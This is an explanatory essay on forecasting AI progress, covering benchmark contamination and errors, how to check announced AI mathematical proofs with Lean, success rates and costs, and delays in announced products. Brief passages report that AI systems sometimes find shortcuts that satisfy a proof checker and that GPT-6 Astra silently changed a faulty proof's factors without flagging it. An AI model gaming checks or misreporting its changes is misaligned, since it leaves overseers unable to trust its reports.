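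Once a benchmark is well known, developers have a reason to train towards it. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) attributes saturation both to more capable models and to the likely presence of test data in training. Epoch AI could check for leaked answers on FrontierMath Tier 4 because OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions but not to the other 20. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18 percent of the problems OpenAI could see and 50 percent of those it could not. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 25 and 55 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro. Memorised answers would have produced the opposite pattern. However, this check can't detect training on thousands of similar problems, which would raise both scores.

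A forecaster can better predict future scores by counting the problems that any model has solved in any run. In October 2025 the best score in a single run on FrontierMath's easier tiers was 29 percent, but Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) found that models had collectively solved 57 percent of the problems at least once. GPT-5 alone solved 29 percent in one run and 46 percent at least once over 32 runs. If a model can solve a problem occasionally, a later model will probably solve it reliably, and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 50 percent in a single run on the same problems. The method works only where lucky guesses are rare. FrontierMath answers are hard to guess because they are typically large integers or complicated expressions, but on a multiple-choice test, random guessing would eventually get every question right at least once.

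### Faulty items

In its October 2025 analysis, Epoch AI also tried to estimate the limit on what the models of the day could solve with repeated runs. Each doubling of the number of runs helped GPT-5 less than the one before. Epoch AI estimated that the models together would solve less than 70 percent of the problems even if it ran them again and again. To be cautious, it assumed that 10 percent of the problems had errors, up from an original estimate of 7 percent, and concluded that about 20 percent were probably too hard for those models.

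The audit eight months later found errors in 42 percent of the whole benchmark. In the easier tiers, Epoch AI corrected 123 of 300 problems and removed 5, so only 57 percent had been sound. Models had solved the same share by October 2025. Much of what looked like a limit on AI may have been errors in the test, though the match may be a coincidence, and some models had probably got credit on faulty problems. Epoch AI had also picked ten of the unsolved problems and given GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, all of which failed. GPT-5 would fail this way whether a problem was very hard or its answer key was wrong.

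Selecting problems that models fail also selects faulty ones. In the example above, suppose that 50 of the 1,000 problems have wrong answer keys. The model is marked wrong on all 50, along with 50 sound problems. The share of problems with wrong keys rises from 5 percent in the original pool to 50 percent in the benchmark, so no future model can score above 50 percent by answering correctly.

In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that asks models to repair real software faults. At least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had flawed tests, which could reject correct repairs. OpenAI had chosen those 138 because models often failed them, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16 percent of the 500, and the rate among the other 362 is unknown. OpenAI also found signs that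 leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A score well above 84 percent should therefore make a forecaster suspicious, because the model may have passed flawed tests by remembering the expected repair.

For SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, OpenAI put the share of flawed tasks at about 30 percent of all 731. Because that figure covers the whole benchmark, it should be compared with the minimum of 16 percent for SWE-bench Verified rather than the 59.4 percent, which covers only part of that benchmark. OpenAI competes on both tests and benefits if readers blame the test for a poor score. An outsider can check that explanation by looking at the individual tasks, which is easier when they are public software bugs than when they are secret mathematics problems.

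Errors in a benchmark affect comparisons between models less than they affect forecasts of a particular score. Epoch AI found that all models scored higher on the corrected FrontierMath, but their rankings were similar to before. Someone who used the old scores only to judge which company was ahead would not have been misled much.

### What a high score establishes

Even a test without errors may not measure what its name suggests. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to. A spelling test that a teacher reads aloud in a noisy classroom has poor construct validity, because it partly measures hearing. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, just under half of which came with no argument or evidence about their construct validity. The paper concludes that many benchmarks are "largely useless",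 which goes further than the review does, because a benchmark may be valid even if its builder never checked.

Correct answers to Tier 4 problems can be misleading. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. Jay Pantone, who wrote two other problems, judged the models' solutions valid but noted that they used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Shortcuts are fine for someone who only needs the answer, but a forecaster who treats the score as a measure of original reasoning will overestimate the model.

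*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post from early 2025, argues that outsiders can't interpret scores on hidden problems at all. Its author, a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), had been alarmed by o3's score of 25 percent. The score had also shocked Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI, who expected o3 to "crush the IMO". OpenAI then released o3-mini, a smaller model that scored 32 percent on FrontierMath. When the author gave o3-mini problems from a Hungarian high school competition, it did worse than he had in ninth grade.

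He suspected the type of answer was responsible. FrontierMath problems require a number or another short expression that a computer can check, whereas mathematicians mostly write proofs. He knew from organising competitions that creative problems with numerical answers are hard to write. If a later model scored 60 percent, he would not know whether it had advanced by one school year or reached the level of a researcher. He could not settle this by reading the problems because most were secret. He also found within five minutes that the first public example, which had been online for four months, made no sense as written.

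Part of the gap had a simpler explanation. In Epoch AI's own test, o3-mini scored only 11 percent, and Glazer replied to the post that OpenAI's results had used much longer reasoning than customers could get. The author was right that o3-mini's score was weak evidence of its ability to write proofs, but proofs did not stay out of reach for AI systems, which reached gold-medal standard at the IMO that July. Secrecy is also less of an obstacle when Epoch AI publishes the problem writers' reactions. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the topologist Joel Hass, he suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too. His reaction is better evidence of the model's ability than one more point on its score.

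One question about benchmarks of paid work is whether they measure anything that ordinary tests don't. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate professional work and multi-step tasks that use software tools. The main analysis used scores on these four benchmarks and eight others from 96 model configurations, counting each effort setting of a model as a separate configuration.

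Zhu first looked for groups of benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.79. Release dates accounted for about half the variation in the general ability behind the scores, so the benchmarks are correlated partly because newer models tend to do better on all of them. The economic benchmarks did not form a group of their own, either before or after Zhu adjusted for release dates.

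Zhu then hid the scores on one economic benchmark at a time and predicted them from the other eleven. Using three underlying abilities gave modestly better predictions than using one, reducing the average squared error by 0.037 on a scale where each benchmark's scores have a variance of 1. This gain appeared with the linear methods that fitted best, but with methods based on decision trees, three abilities predicted worse than one. Using three abilities also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, so the result suggests that models have more than one ability, but not that they have a distinct economic ability.

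A single index can miss differences in a model's abilities across fields. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on an index of mathematics benchmarks but scored 164 on a software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A record on a new economic benchmark is still mostly evidence that a model is better in general. Zhu did not compare the scores with actual paid work, so the study doesn't show how much of that work a high-scoring model could do.

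### A benchmark's first month

In a benchmark's first month, a forecaster should look for a human baseline, find out how the builders chose the items, estimate the error rate and the highest possible score, and find a second test of the same ability. FrontierMath Erdős is useful practice because Epoch AI launched it on 1 September 2026.

A human baseline shows whether a low score means that AI is worse than people. ARC Prize confirmed that at least two people had solved each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, so a score of 3 percent showed a real gap. Epoch AI staff laid out the labelled pieces of IKEA furniture and asked AI systems which step of the manual first used each piece. The top models scored about 40 percent, while informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour. Mathematicians would have scored zero on FrontierMath Erdős on the day the builders closed the list,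 since nobody had solved any of the problems. Astra's 3 percent therefore doesn't place it below human mathematicians.

To judge the selection, the forecaster needs to know how large the original pool was and which models the builders tested on it. Bloom chose the 68 Erdős problems from 652 open ones for their mathematical interest and difficulty. A model that solved 3 percent of the 68 might solve a larger share of the 584 he left out, so the score is a poor estimate of how many open Erdős problems AI could solve.

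The forecaster can estimate the error rate by giving a few public items to a specialist, and should ask which way an error would move the score. FrontierMath's wrong answer keys mostly lowered scores. In FrontierMath Erdős, a system has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. This rules out faulty proofs, but the question itself could be mistranslated into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* says that 50 of the translations came from an existing Google project and that AI produced the other 18. A mistranslated question could be much easier than the real one, which could make the score too high. Since there were only two successes, a specialist could check both translations in the first month.

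The highest possible score depends on errors in the problems, the budget and whether the tasks can be done. At least one mathematician knew the answer to every sound Tier 4 problem, but nobody knows whether each Erdős conjecture can feasibly be proved or disproved. Adamczewski and Bloom limit each system to $300 per problem, or $20,400 for the full set, so scores could rise as prices fall. Scores could also rise if mathematicians publish solutions and later models learn them in training.

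A second test shows how far the ability extends. In advanced mathematics, Astra scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4, where the problems have known answers, and 3 percent on FrontierMath Erdős, where they don't. Someone who saw only one of these scores might think that AI had mastered research mathematics or that it had barely started. Grading by people can provide another kind of second test. Epoch AI recommends using settings where people already judge each other's work, as when official IMO judges graded AI solutions in 2025 by the same criteria they used for human contestants.

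None of these checks gives a date for saturation. Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-2 both went from single figures to over 90 percent in about fourteen months, but they are famous partly because they saturated so fast. Zhu cites a 2026 study by Akhtar and colleagues in which nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated, with older ones more likely to be. Even benchmark builders can predict saturation too late. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reports that when the best FrontierMath score was 50 percent, the team behind it expected saturation within a year or two. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had scored 87 percent on the corrected version of the easier tiers. For FrontierMath Erdős, a forecaster could defend a range from under 10 percent to well over 50 percent for the best score in September 2027, and should narrow it as soon as a second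 model solves a problem that Astra could not.

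## Checking an announced discovery

When an AI system settles an open problem, as GPT-6 Astra did with two of the FrontierMath Erdős questions, outsiders can examine the result itself by reading a proof, running a program, or making a molecule and testing it in their own laboratory. A presenter can edit a video or hide a human operator, but these tricks can't make a false theorem true. One correct proof therefore shows that the system could produce it, with whatever help it had.

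A proof does not show the failed attempts, the computing cost or the hints that people supplied, so it is weak evidence of how well the system would do on the next problem. Before using an announced discovery as evidence, a forecaster should find out whether the result is correct, whether it is new, who contributed to it and who judged it.

### Whether the result is correct

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased system had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can. The company published a 166-page paper and a version of the proof in Lean, the language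 that FrontierMath Erdős also requires.

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Unless the kernel has a bug, it will catch a wrong sign that a person reading 166 pages could easily miss.

When Lean accepts a proof, the statement at the top of the file follows from the assumptions in the code. Whether that settles the original problem depends on several other things. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London argues that AI-generated code needs testing before anyone relies on it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists Buzzard's four questions:

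- Does the formal statement match the problem as mathematicians understand it?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the theorem as stated?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

A proof could pass the compilation test and fail the others, for example if someone changed a definition so that the theorem became trivial. Buzzard takes the risk of a kernel bug seriously because Lean has already had one and because AI systems sometimes find shortcuts that satisfy a checker.

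The exact statement matters for Navier-Stokes. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists "Navier-Stokes forced blowup" among theorems with formal proofs, presumably meaning OpenAI's. "Forced" means that something outside the fluid pushes on it. The Clay Institute's problem allows such a force, but the theorem does not show that a fluid can break down by itself. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed that stronger result on 20 November. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, they had not yet released a numerical certificate on which their proof depends.

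Lean code may also prove the right theorem with a different argument from the one in the paper it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The statement is true, but the proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked Astra to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors without flagging the change, and the code compiled. Anyone who heard only that the Lean proof had compiled might have trusted the faulty version.

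Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the paper and the code for the Navier-Stokes proof. One step in the paper limits the size of a function and its derivatives (rates of change) using four further orders of derivatives of another function, while the closest result in the code needs five. A later limit, on an effect of pressure, differs in the code and rests on a different argument. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the code shows the theorem is correct. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

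NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) found that mathematicians believed the proof but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the proof could advance the field after "some serious re-writing". This difference between believing a proof and learning from it hardly matters for a forecast about whether AI can settle famous problems, but it matters more for one about whether AI can write papers that mathematicians can use.

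OpenAI's next release was much larger and less completely checked. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, as well as a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had come with Lean code. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

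The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4 percent of the total, but this is a poor estimate of the error rate because specialists had not had time to read most of the others, and some of the revisions may have been minor. About 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs as of late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but expected errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs that Lean had not checked. Buzzard wrote in November that nobody had systematically run the necessary tests on the results with Lean code, so not all of those are settled either.

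A forecaster could reasonably believe that the model had solved many open problems and still refuse to rely on any particular unchecked manuscript. Errors in different manuscripts are not independent, as the three withdrawals show. If a forecast depends on one result, it is worth finding out which other manuscripts that result relies on.

Mathematicians tested another claim much more thoroughly. On 20 November Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Anthropic's model Claude and published no full written proof. Within a day, members of the Lean community had used two independent tools to confirm that his theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. That statement already existed, so Alpöge could not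 have worded it to suit his proof. Community members also ran the proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, since one bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the two organisations behind Lean and Mathlib then declared "full confidence" in the proof. Their certificate covers the classical hypothesis but not the more general version, about a wider family of functions, that Alpöge also claimed.

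### Whether the result is new

Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show whether someone had already proved the theorem. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. He relied on a website, run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, that listed the problems as open. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom quickly explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. OpenAI's researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

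An expert who checked only the logic of those solutions could have found nothing wrong. To check the claim of discovery, someone who knew the field had to search the literature, including older papers that described the problem in different words. A website's list reflects what its editor knows, and no editor can know the literature on hundreds of problems. The risk of missing an earlier solution is much lower for a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, because a published proof would have been famous.

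GPT-5 was still useful for finding earlier work, which mathematicians often struggle to do when that work is scattered or uses inconsistent terms. Terence Tao regarded such time-saving help as AI's most immediate value to mathematics. The episode was good evidence for a forecast about AI as a research assistant but almost no evidence about its ability to find new proofs.

The embarrassment of 2025 was not evidence that AI would remain unable to find new results. By August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claimed that a model had produced new results resolving Erdős problems 146 and 180. This time the company also published Lean code. A forecaster who had dismissed all such announcements because of the earlier embarrassment would have noticed the change too late.

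### Who contributed

In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic said that Claude had "helped", but they lead to different forecasts. If Claude started from four years of other people's findings, the discovery is evidence that it can extend specialists' work, but much weaker evidence that it could find an enzyme system without their help.

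To judge how much Claude contributed, an outsider would need to see what the group gave it, what it proposed and what the group already suspected. Another team could give the same material to a second model, or to a biologist who had not heard the answer. If either reached the same conclusion easily, most of the discovery was probably already in the material.

Alpöge described how he and Claude divided the work on the Riemann hypothesis. He chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he wrote, and supplied key steps in mathematics that he had not mastered. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which went public that week, so he had a reason to overstate Claude's contribution. But his account is unusually specific, and few mathematicians would want to admit that they could not fully explain their own proof.

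For forecasting, the proof is therefore evidence of what an expert can do with Claude over months of work. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarises, so they are better evidence of what a model can do once someone has given it a problem. One exception was the paper on the Riemann zeta function, which people edited to make it easier to read and which came from work that did not follow the standard procedure, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

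Choosing the problem is also part of the work, and OpenAI did not publish its prompts. Some of the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians doubted that anyone at the company had thought of them. They suggested that the model had generated these questions itself. Infobae says OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model did more of the research than a system that only answers questions. It may also have chosen questions it was well suited to answer, which would make its success rate a poor guide to how it would do on other people's questions.

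The origins of the Navier-Stokes proof are in dispute. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, OpenAI says it began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a related problem. The two mathematicians alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. Outsiders can't settle this by reading the proof. Even on OpenAI's account, the system had human help in choosing its target, because the company used a rumour of progress on a related problem to judge where a large effort might succeed.

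### Who judged the result

The value of an expert's verdict depends partly on who chose the expert. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each model solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 out of 42. In an interview with Scientific American, OpenAI's team discussed its model not answering the sixth.

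The IMO's official coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions by the criteria they used for students. OpenAI instead recruited three former IMO medallists, who graded its solutions independently and then agreed on the scores. Both models scored 35, the gold threshold that year, so either would have dropped to silver if its graders had taken off a single point. A strict coordinator might have deducted a point for a gap that OpenAI's graders forgave, since they did not have the coordinators' marking guidelines.

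Google DeepMind's announcement was therefore better evidence for a question about medals. The difference was small for a question about whether AI could solve such problems, because OpenAI published its solutions for anyone to check. Neither grading procedure measured how much computing the model had used or how many draft solutions it had discarded.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. This is half of another Millennium Prize Problem. The other half, the "mass gap", is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles, and OpenAI's proof does not address it. The experts who assessed the claim had access to a paper that nobody else could read.

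OpenAI kept the 1,147-page written proof private and convened five outside physicists to assess the result. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. Until then, outsiders had only OpenAI's claim. The physicists had checked that the Lean statement corresponded to the problem, and they published about a million lines of code, but they did not claim to fully understand the written proof. Because OpenAI chose them, their approval alone would deserve some caution, but other people can now test the code.

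A forecast about an official prize also depends on the institution that awards it. In early December the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge its prize for the Riemann hypothesis, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era". OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize for Navier-Stokes. A question about who receives the money could therefore resolve No even if the proof is correct and everyone accepts it.

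### From discoveries to a success rate

OpenAI said that each of its ten results in August 2026 had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving. The ten proofs would look the same whether OpenAI had tried only those ten problems or 200. If it tried only ten, its success rate was 100 percent. If it tried 200 at $2,000 each, the rate was 5 percent and each solution cost $40,000 once the failed attempts are included.

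To estimate a success rate, a forecaster needs a list of problems fixed in advance, a budget for each problem and a count of the failures. FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI's set of 68 open problems, has all three. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the problems within the set's limit of $300 per problem. All reported attempts together solved 5 and cost over $220,000.

| Count | Solved | Share of the 68 | Cost per solved problem |
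|---|---|---|---|
| Astra under the fixed budget | 2 | 2.9% | At most $10,200 |
| All reported attempts | 5 | 7.4% | Over $44,000 |

The 2.9 percent is the better starting point for a question such as "If someone gives Astra another problem like these and $300, will it solve it?" It is still a rough estimate, because with two successes in 68 tries, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 10 percent. A forecaster also has to judge how similar the new problem is to the 68, since Bloom selected them partly for their difficulty.

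The 7.4 percent is the share of these problems that AI has solved at all. Like the count of FrontierMath problems that any model had solved at least once, it is more useful for forecasting later scores, and it can't be used as the chance that one attempt will succeed. The extra spending produced only three more solutions, at a cost of at least $66,000 each if the $220,000 includes the $20,400 limit for Astra's budgeted run.

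A low success rate matters less when a computer can reject the failures. Suppose a system solves 3 percent of problems and returns only proofs that Lean accepts. A user who wants some new theorems, and doesn't mind which, pays for about 33 attempts per solution but never has to read the 32 failures. Without Lean, a mathematician would have to examine all 33 plausible proofs to find the correct one, and that time could easily cost more than the computing. The same success rate could therefore be good enough for research in pure mathematics but useless in a field where each candidate needs a laboratory test. It would also be useless to someone who needs one particular problem solved.

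The October release allows only a rough estimate of the model's success rate. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published 372 families of results, a ratio of 9.3 percent. But a family can contain several results, and the company released only those it considered significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The true rate is higher if the model also solved many minor problems that OpenAI left out, and lower if many of the unchecked proofs are wrong. Astra's 2.9 percent came from different problems and a different budget, so comparing the two rates doesn't show that the unreleased model is three times as good.

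Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Mathematicians could then see which fields the failures came from and whether the model did worse on well-known problems than on obscure ones. They could also try the next model on the same problems.

The cost of one success can be as misleading as the number of successes. OpenAI says that its average October result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. For Navier-Stokes, it ran roughly 10,000 agents for 88 hours, which produced about 130 billion output tokens. At Astra's list price of $50 per million, those tokens would cost $6.5 million, and the 300 billion used on all the problems in that effort would cost $15 million. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge alleged the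 same $15 million figure. OpenAI used an unreleased model with no list price, so its real costs may have been quite different. But a forecaster who expects ordinary researchers to get results like the Navier-Stokes proof should allow for a budget thousands of times larger than the $2,000 OpenAI reported for each of its August results.

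## Forecasting when an announced product will arrive

OpenAI published its 722 mathematics manuscripts without releasing the model that wrote them. Mathematicians could check the proofs but could only guess when they could use the model. A promised date makes the guess easier, although companies often miss their dates. A forecaster can start with how late earlier products were, then adjust for the company and the product.

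### How late announced software was

Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao compared promised and actual shipping dates for 123 software products that companies announced between 1985 and 1995. In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), they report that 47 percent of the products shipped more than three months late and only 6 shipped early. The average delay was 3.5 months.

On average, products promised for the following month were about as late as those promised for the following year, so a forecaster should add a few months to the promised date rather than extend the wait by a percentage. Doubling the wait, for example, would add two months to a product due in two months but eighteen months to one due in eighteen months.

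The sample came from products that people had nominated for a newsletter's "vapor" list. "Vaporware" is a mocking name for products that companies announce long before they can deliver them, if they ever do. If people tended to nominate products they suspected would be late, the sample would overstate the delays of ordinary software. But the researchers also needed a known shipping date for each product, which excluded cancelled products. The 47 percent is therefore a share of the products that shipped, and may leave out the worst failures.

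A forecaster needs separate data on cancellations. *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?*, by Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan, cites a 1995 survey of 8,000 American software projects, more than 30 percent of which were cancelled before completion. That rate is probably too high for announced products, because a company usually announces a project only after doing some work on it and would be embarrassed to drop it.

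Wu and colleagues also ran their own survey and found shorter delays. They asked senior marketing staff at makers of computer hardware, software and telecommunications equipment about the latest product each had announced in advance during the previous two years. Of the 113 products, 80 were late, by an average of 9.3 weeks. If the other 33 count as zero weeks late, the overall average is 6.6 weeks, less than half the average Bayus, Jain and Rao found.

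Several things could explain the gap. Only 16 percent of the people contacted returned the survey, and those with an embarrassing delay may have been less willing to reply. The two-year window also left out products announced earlier that companies were still struggling to finish. On the other hand, nobody had picked the surveyed products for a vapor list. The two studies give a reasonable range for ordinary technology products, but neither included anything like a present-day AI model.

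### Why companies announce early

Some companies announce products early so that customers and partners can prepare. Others want to stop customers from buying a competitor's product in the meantime. This can work even if the announced product fails. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005) cites a study which found that the early announcement of DIVX, a rival format, slowed the adoption of DVDs.

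Bayus, Jain and Rao modelled a different motive, which is to discourage rivals from developing a competing product. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival would earn $20 million if it had the market to itself and lose $10 million if the announced product reached the market first. The rival would expect to break even if it thought the announced date had a two-thirds chance of being true, because 20 × 1/3 = 10 × 2/3. If an early date makes the rival think the chance is higher, the rival gives up. A slow developer therefore has a reason to promise the same early date as a fast one.

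In Bayus, Jain and Rao's model, announcing a false date imposes a cost on the developer, which keeps some slow developers honest. Choi and colleagues object that this cost is simply assumed. In their own model, announcements cost nothing and customers cannot sue over a broken promise, so the developer's only reason to be honest is that it will want customers to believe its next announcement.

In the model, a developer makes two products in turn, each either good or poor. The developer learns each product's quality before customers do and announces it while they decide whether to wait. A customer who gets a benefit *w* from the existing product in each of two periods gets 2*w* by buying it now. Waiting gives *w* + *s*, where *s* is the extra benefit expected from the new product, so the customer waits if *s* is greater than *w*.

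The developer always prefers customers to wait. If it had only one product to sell, it would call the product good in any case, and customers would learn nothing from the announcement. With a second product to come, a developer whose first product is poor has to weigh the customers it would gain by lying against those it would lose next time. Let *A* be the share of customers who wait if it claims the product is good, and *B* the share who wait if it admits the truth. Next time, *C* will wait if it was honest and *D* if it lied. Ignoring any discount on later profits, honesty pays if

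*r* × (*C* − *D*) ≥ *A* − *B*,

where *r* is the profit the developer expects per waiting customer next time, divided by the profit per customer on the poor product now.

Suppose that *A* is 62 percent, *B* is 20, *C* is 50 and *D* is 27. Lying then gains 42 percentage points now (*A* − *B*) and loses 23 later (*C* − *D*), so honesty pays only if *r* is at least about 1.8. If a good product earns 4.3 times as much per customer as a poor one, honesty pays only for a developer whose next product has at least a 25 percent chance of being good, since 0.25 × 4.3 + 0.75 × 1 is about 1.8.

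In the model, developers with stronger research have more to lose from a bad reputation, so they are more likely to tell the truth. A promise from a company that expects to sell many more good products therefore deserves more weight than one from a start-up that may not survive to make another promise. However, the model only covers deliberate lies, and concern for reputation can't stop a company from announcing a date that it sincerely believes and then misses.

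There is some evidence that delaying an announced product is expensive for the company. Hendricks and Singhal (1997), in *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm*, studied 101 companies around the day a delay became public. The companies lost an average of 5.25 percent of their market value, or $119 million in 1991 dollars, after adjusting for normal market movements. Part of that loss presumably reflects delayed or lost sales, so the full figure would overstate the penalty for breaking the promise itself.

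A company may also say nothing about a product it is building, so silence is weak evidence that no product exists. Anthropic, for example, confirmed only after a leak that it was testing Claude Mythos. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* models an established company whose announcement could lead a rival to think a market is worth entering. If the company is good at judging markets and would gain few customers by announcing early, it does best to keep quiet so that the rival thinks the market is poor. If it is bad at judging markets, it may announce a product it doesn't intend to build.

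### Which products are likely to be late

Wu and colleagues tested seven possible predictors of delay. Six were associated with delay in the expected direction, although the results for dominant companies and powerful partners were not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

| Predictor | Delay | Can an outsider judge it? |
|---|---|---|
| The announcement answers or pre-empts a competitor | Longer | Often, from the timing |
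| The new product will replace the company's existing sales | Longer | Usually |
| The product is more innovative | Longer | Roughly |
| The company dominates its market | Shorter | Yes |
| Partners can punish the company for being late | Shorter | Partly |
| The company's departments work well together | Shorter | Rarely |
| Top managers insist on meeting dates | Shorter | Partly, from past behaviour |

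Products that threatened a company's existing sales came out later, which surprised Wu and colleagues. They had expected a company to hurry if customers were putting off purchases while they waited. Osborne Computer, for example, announced its next computer too early, lost the sales of its current ones and filed for bankruptcy. The researchers suggest that as the release date approaches, managers become reluctant to replace a product that sells well. They cite IBM, which held back new processor technology and lost ground to competitors.

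The effects were fairly small. The strongest predictor in the main model was cooperation between departments, where one extra point on a seven-point scale was associated with about 1.1 weeks less delay. One extra point for innovativeness was associated with about 0.6 weeks more. A forecaster who knows that a product is highly innovative should therefore move the expected date only by weeks. The managers already knew whether their products had been delayed when they rated their companies, so those whose products were late may have judged the cooperation more harshly.

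Announcements of leading AI models score high on at least two of the factors associated with longer delays. The products are new, and developers often announce them within days of a competitor's announcement. But developers can release a language model over the internet as soon as they are ready, while many products in the 1985–1995 sample had to reach shops on disks.

### What happened to announced AI products

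The AI cases in the table are famous, several of them because they were late, so their average delay would be a poor estimate for the next product. They do show how a product can differ from its announcement.

| Product | Announced | Promised for | Delivered | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's self-driving trip across the United States | October 2016 | End of 2017 | Not by the deadline | Tesla made no such trip in time |
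| Tesla robotaxis | April 2019 | 2020, with over a million cars able to take part | June 2025, in Austin | A few cars, invited riders and an employee in the front passenger seat |
| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | February 2024 | No date at first, later "this year" | December 2024 | Clips of up to 20 seconds instead of a minute; not in the EU or UK at first |
| Personalised Siri | June 2024 | Spring 2025, then "the coming year" | September 2026 | Beta version, with limits on language, region and device |
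| OpenAI's o3-mini | December 2024 | Around the end of January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | On time |
| OpenAI's o3 | December 2024 | Shortly after o3-mini | April 2025 | A different model from the one in the announcement |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Plan reported in September 2026 | October 2026 | Shelved in September 2026 | No public release |

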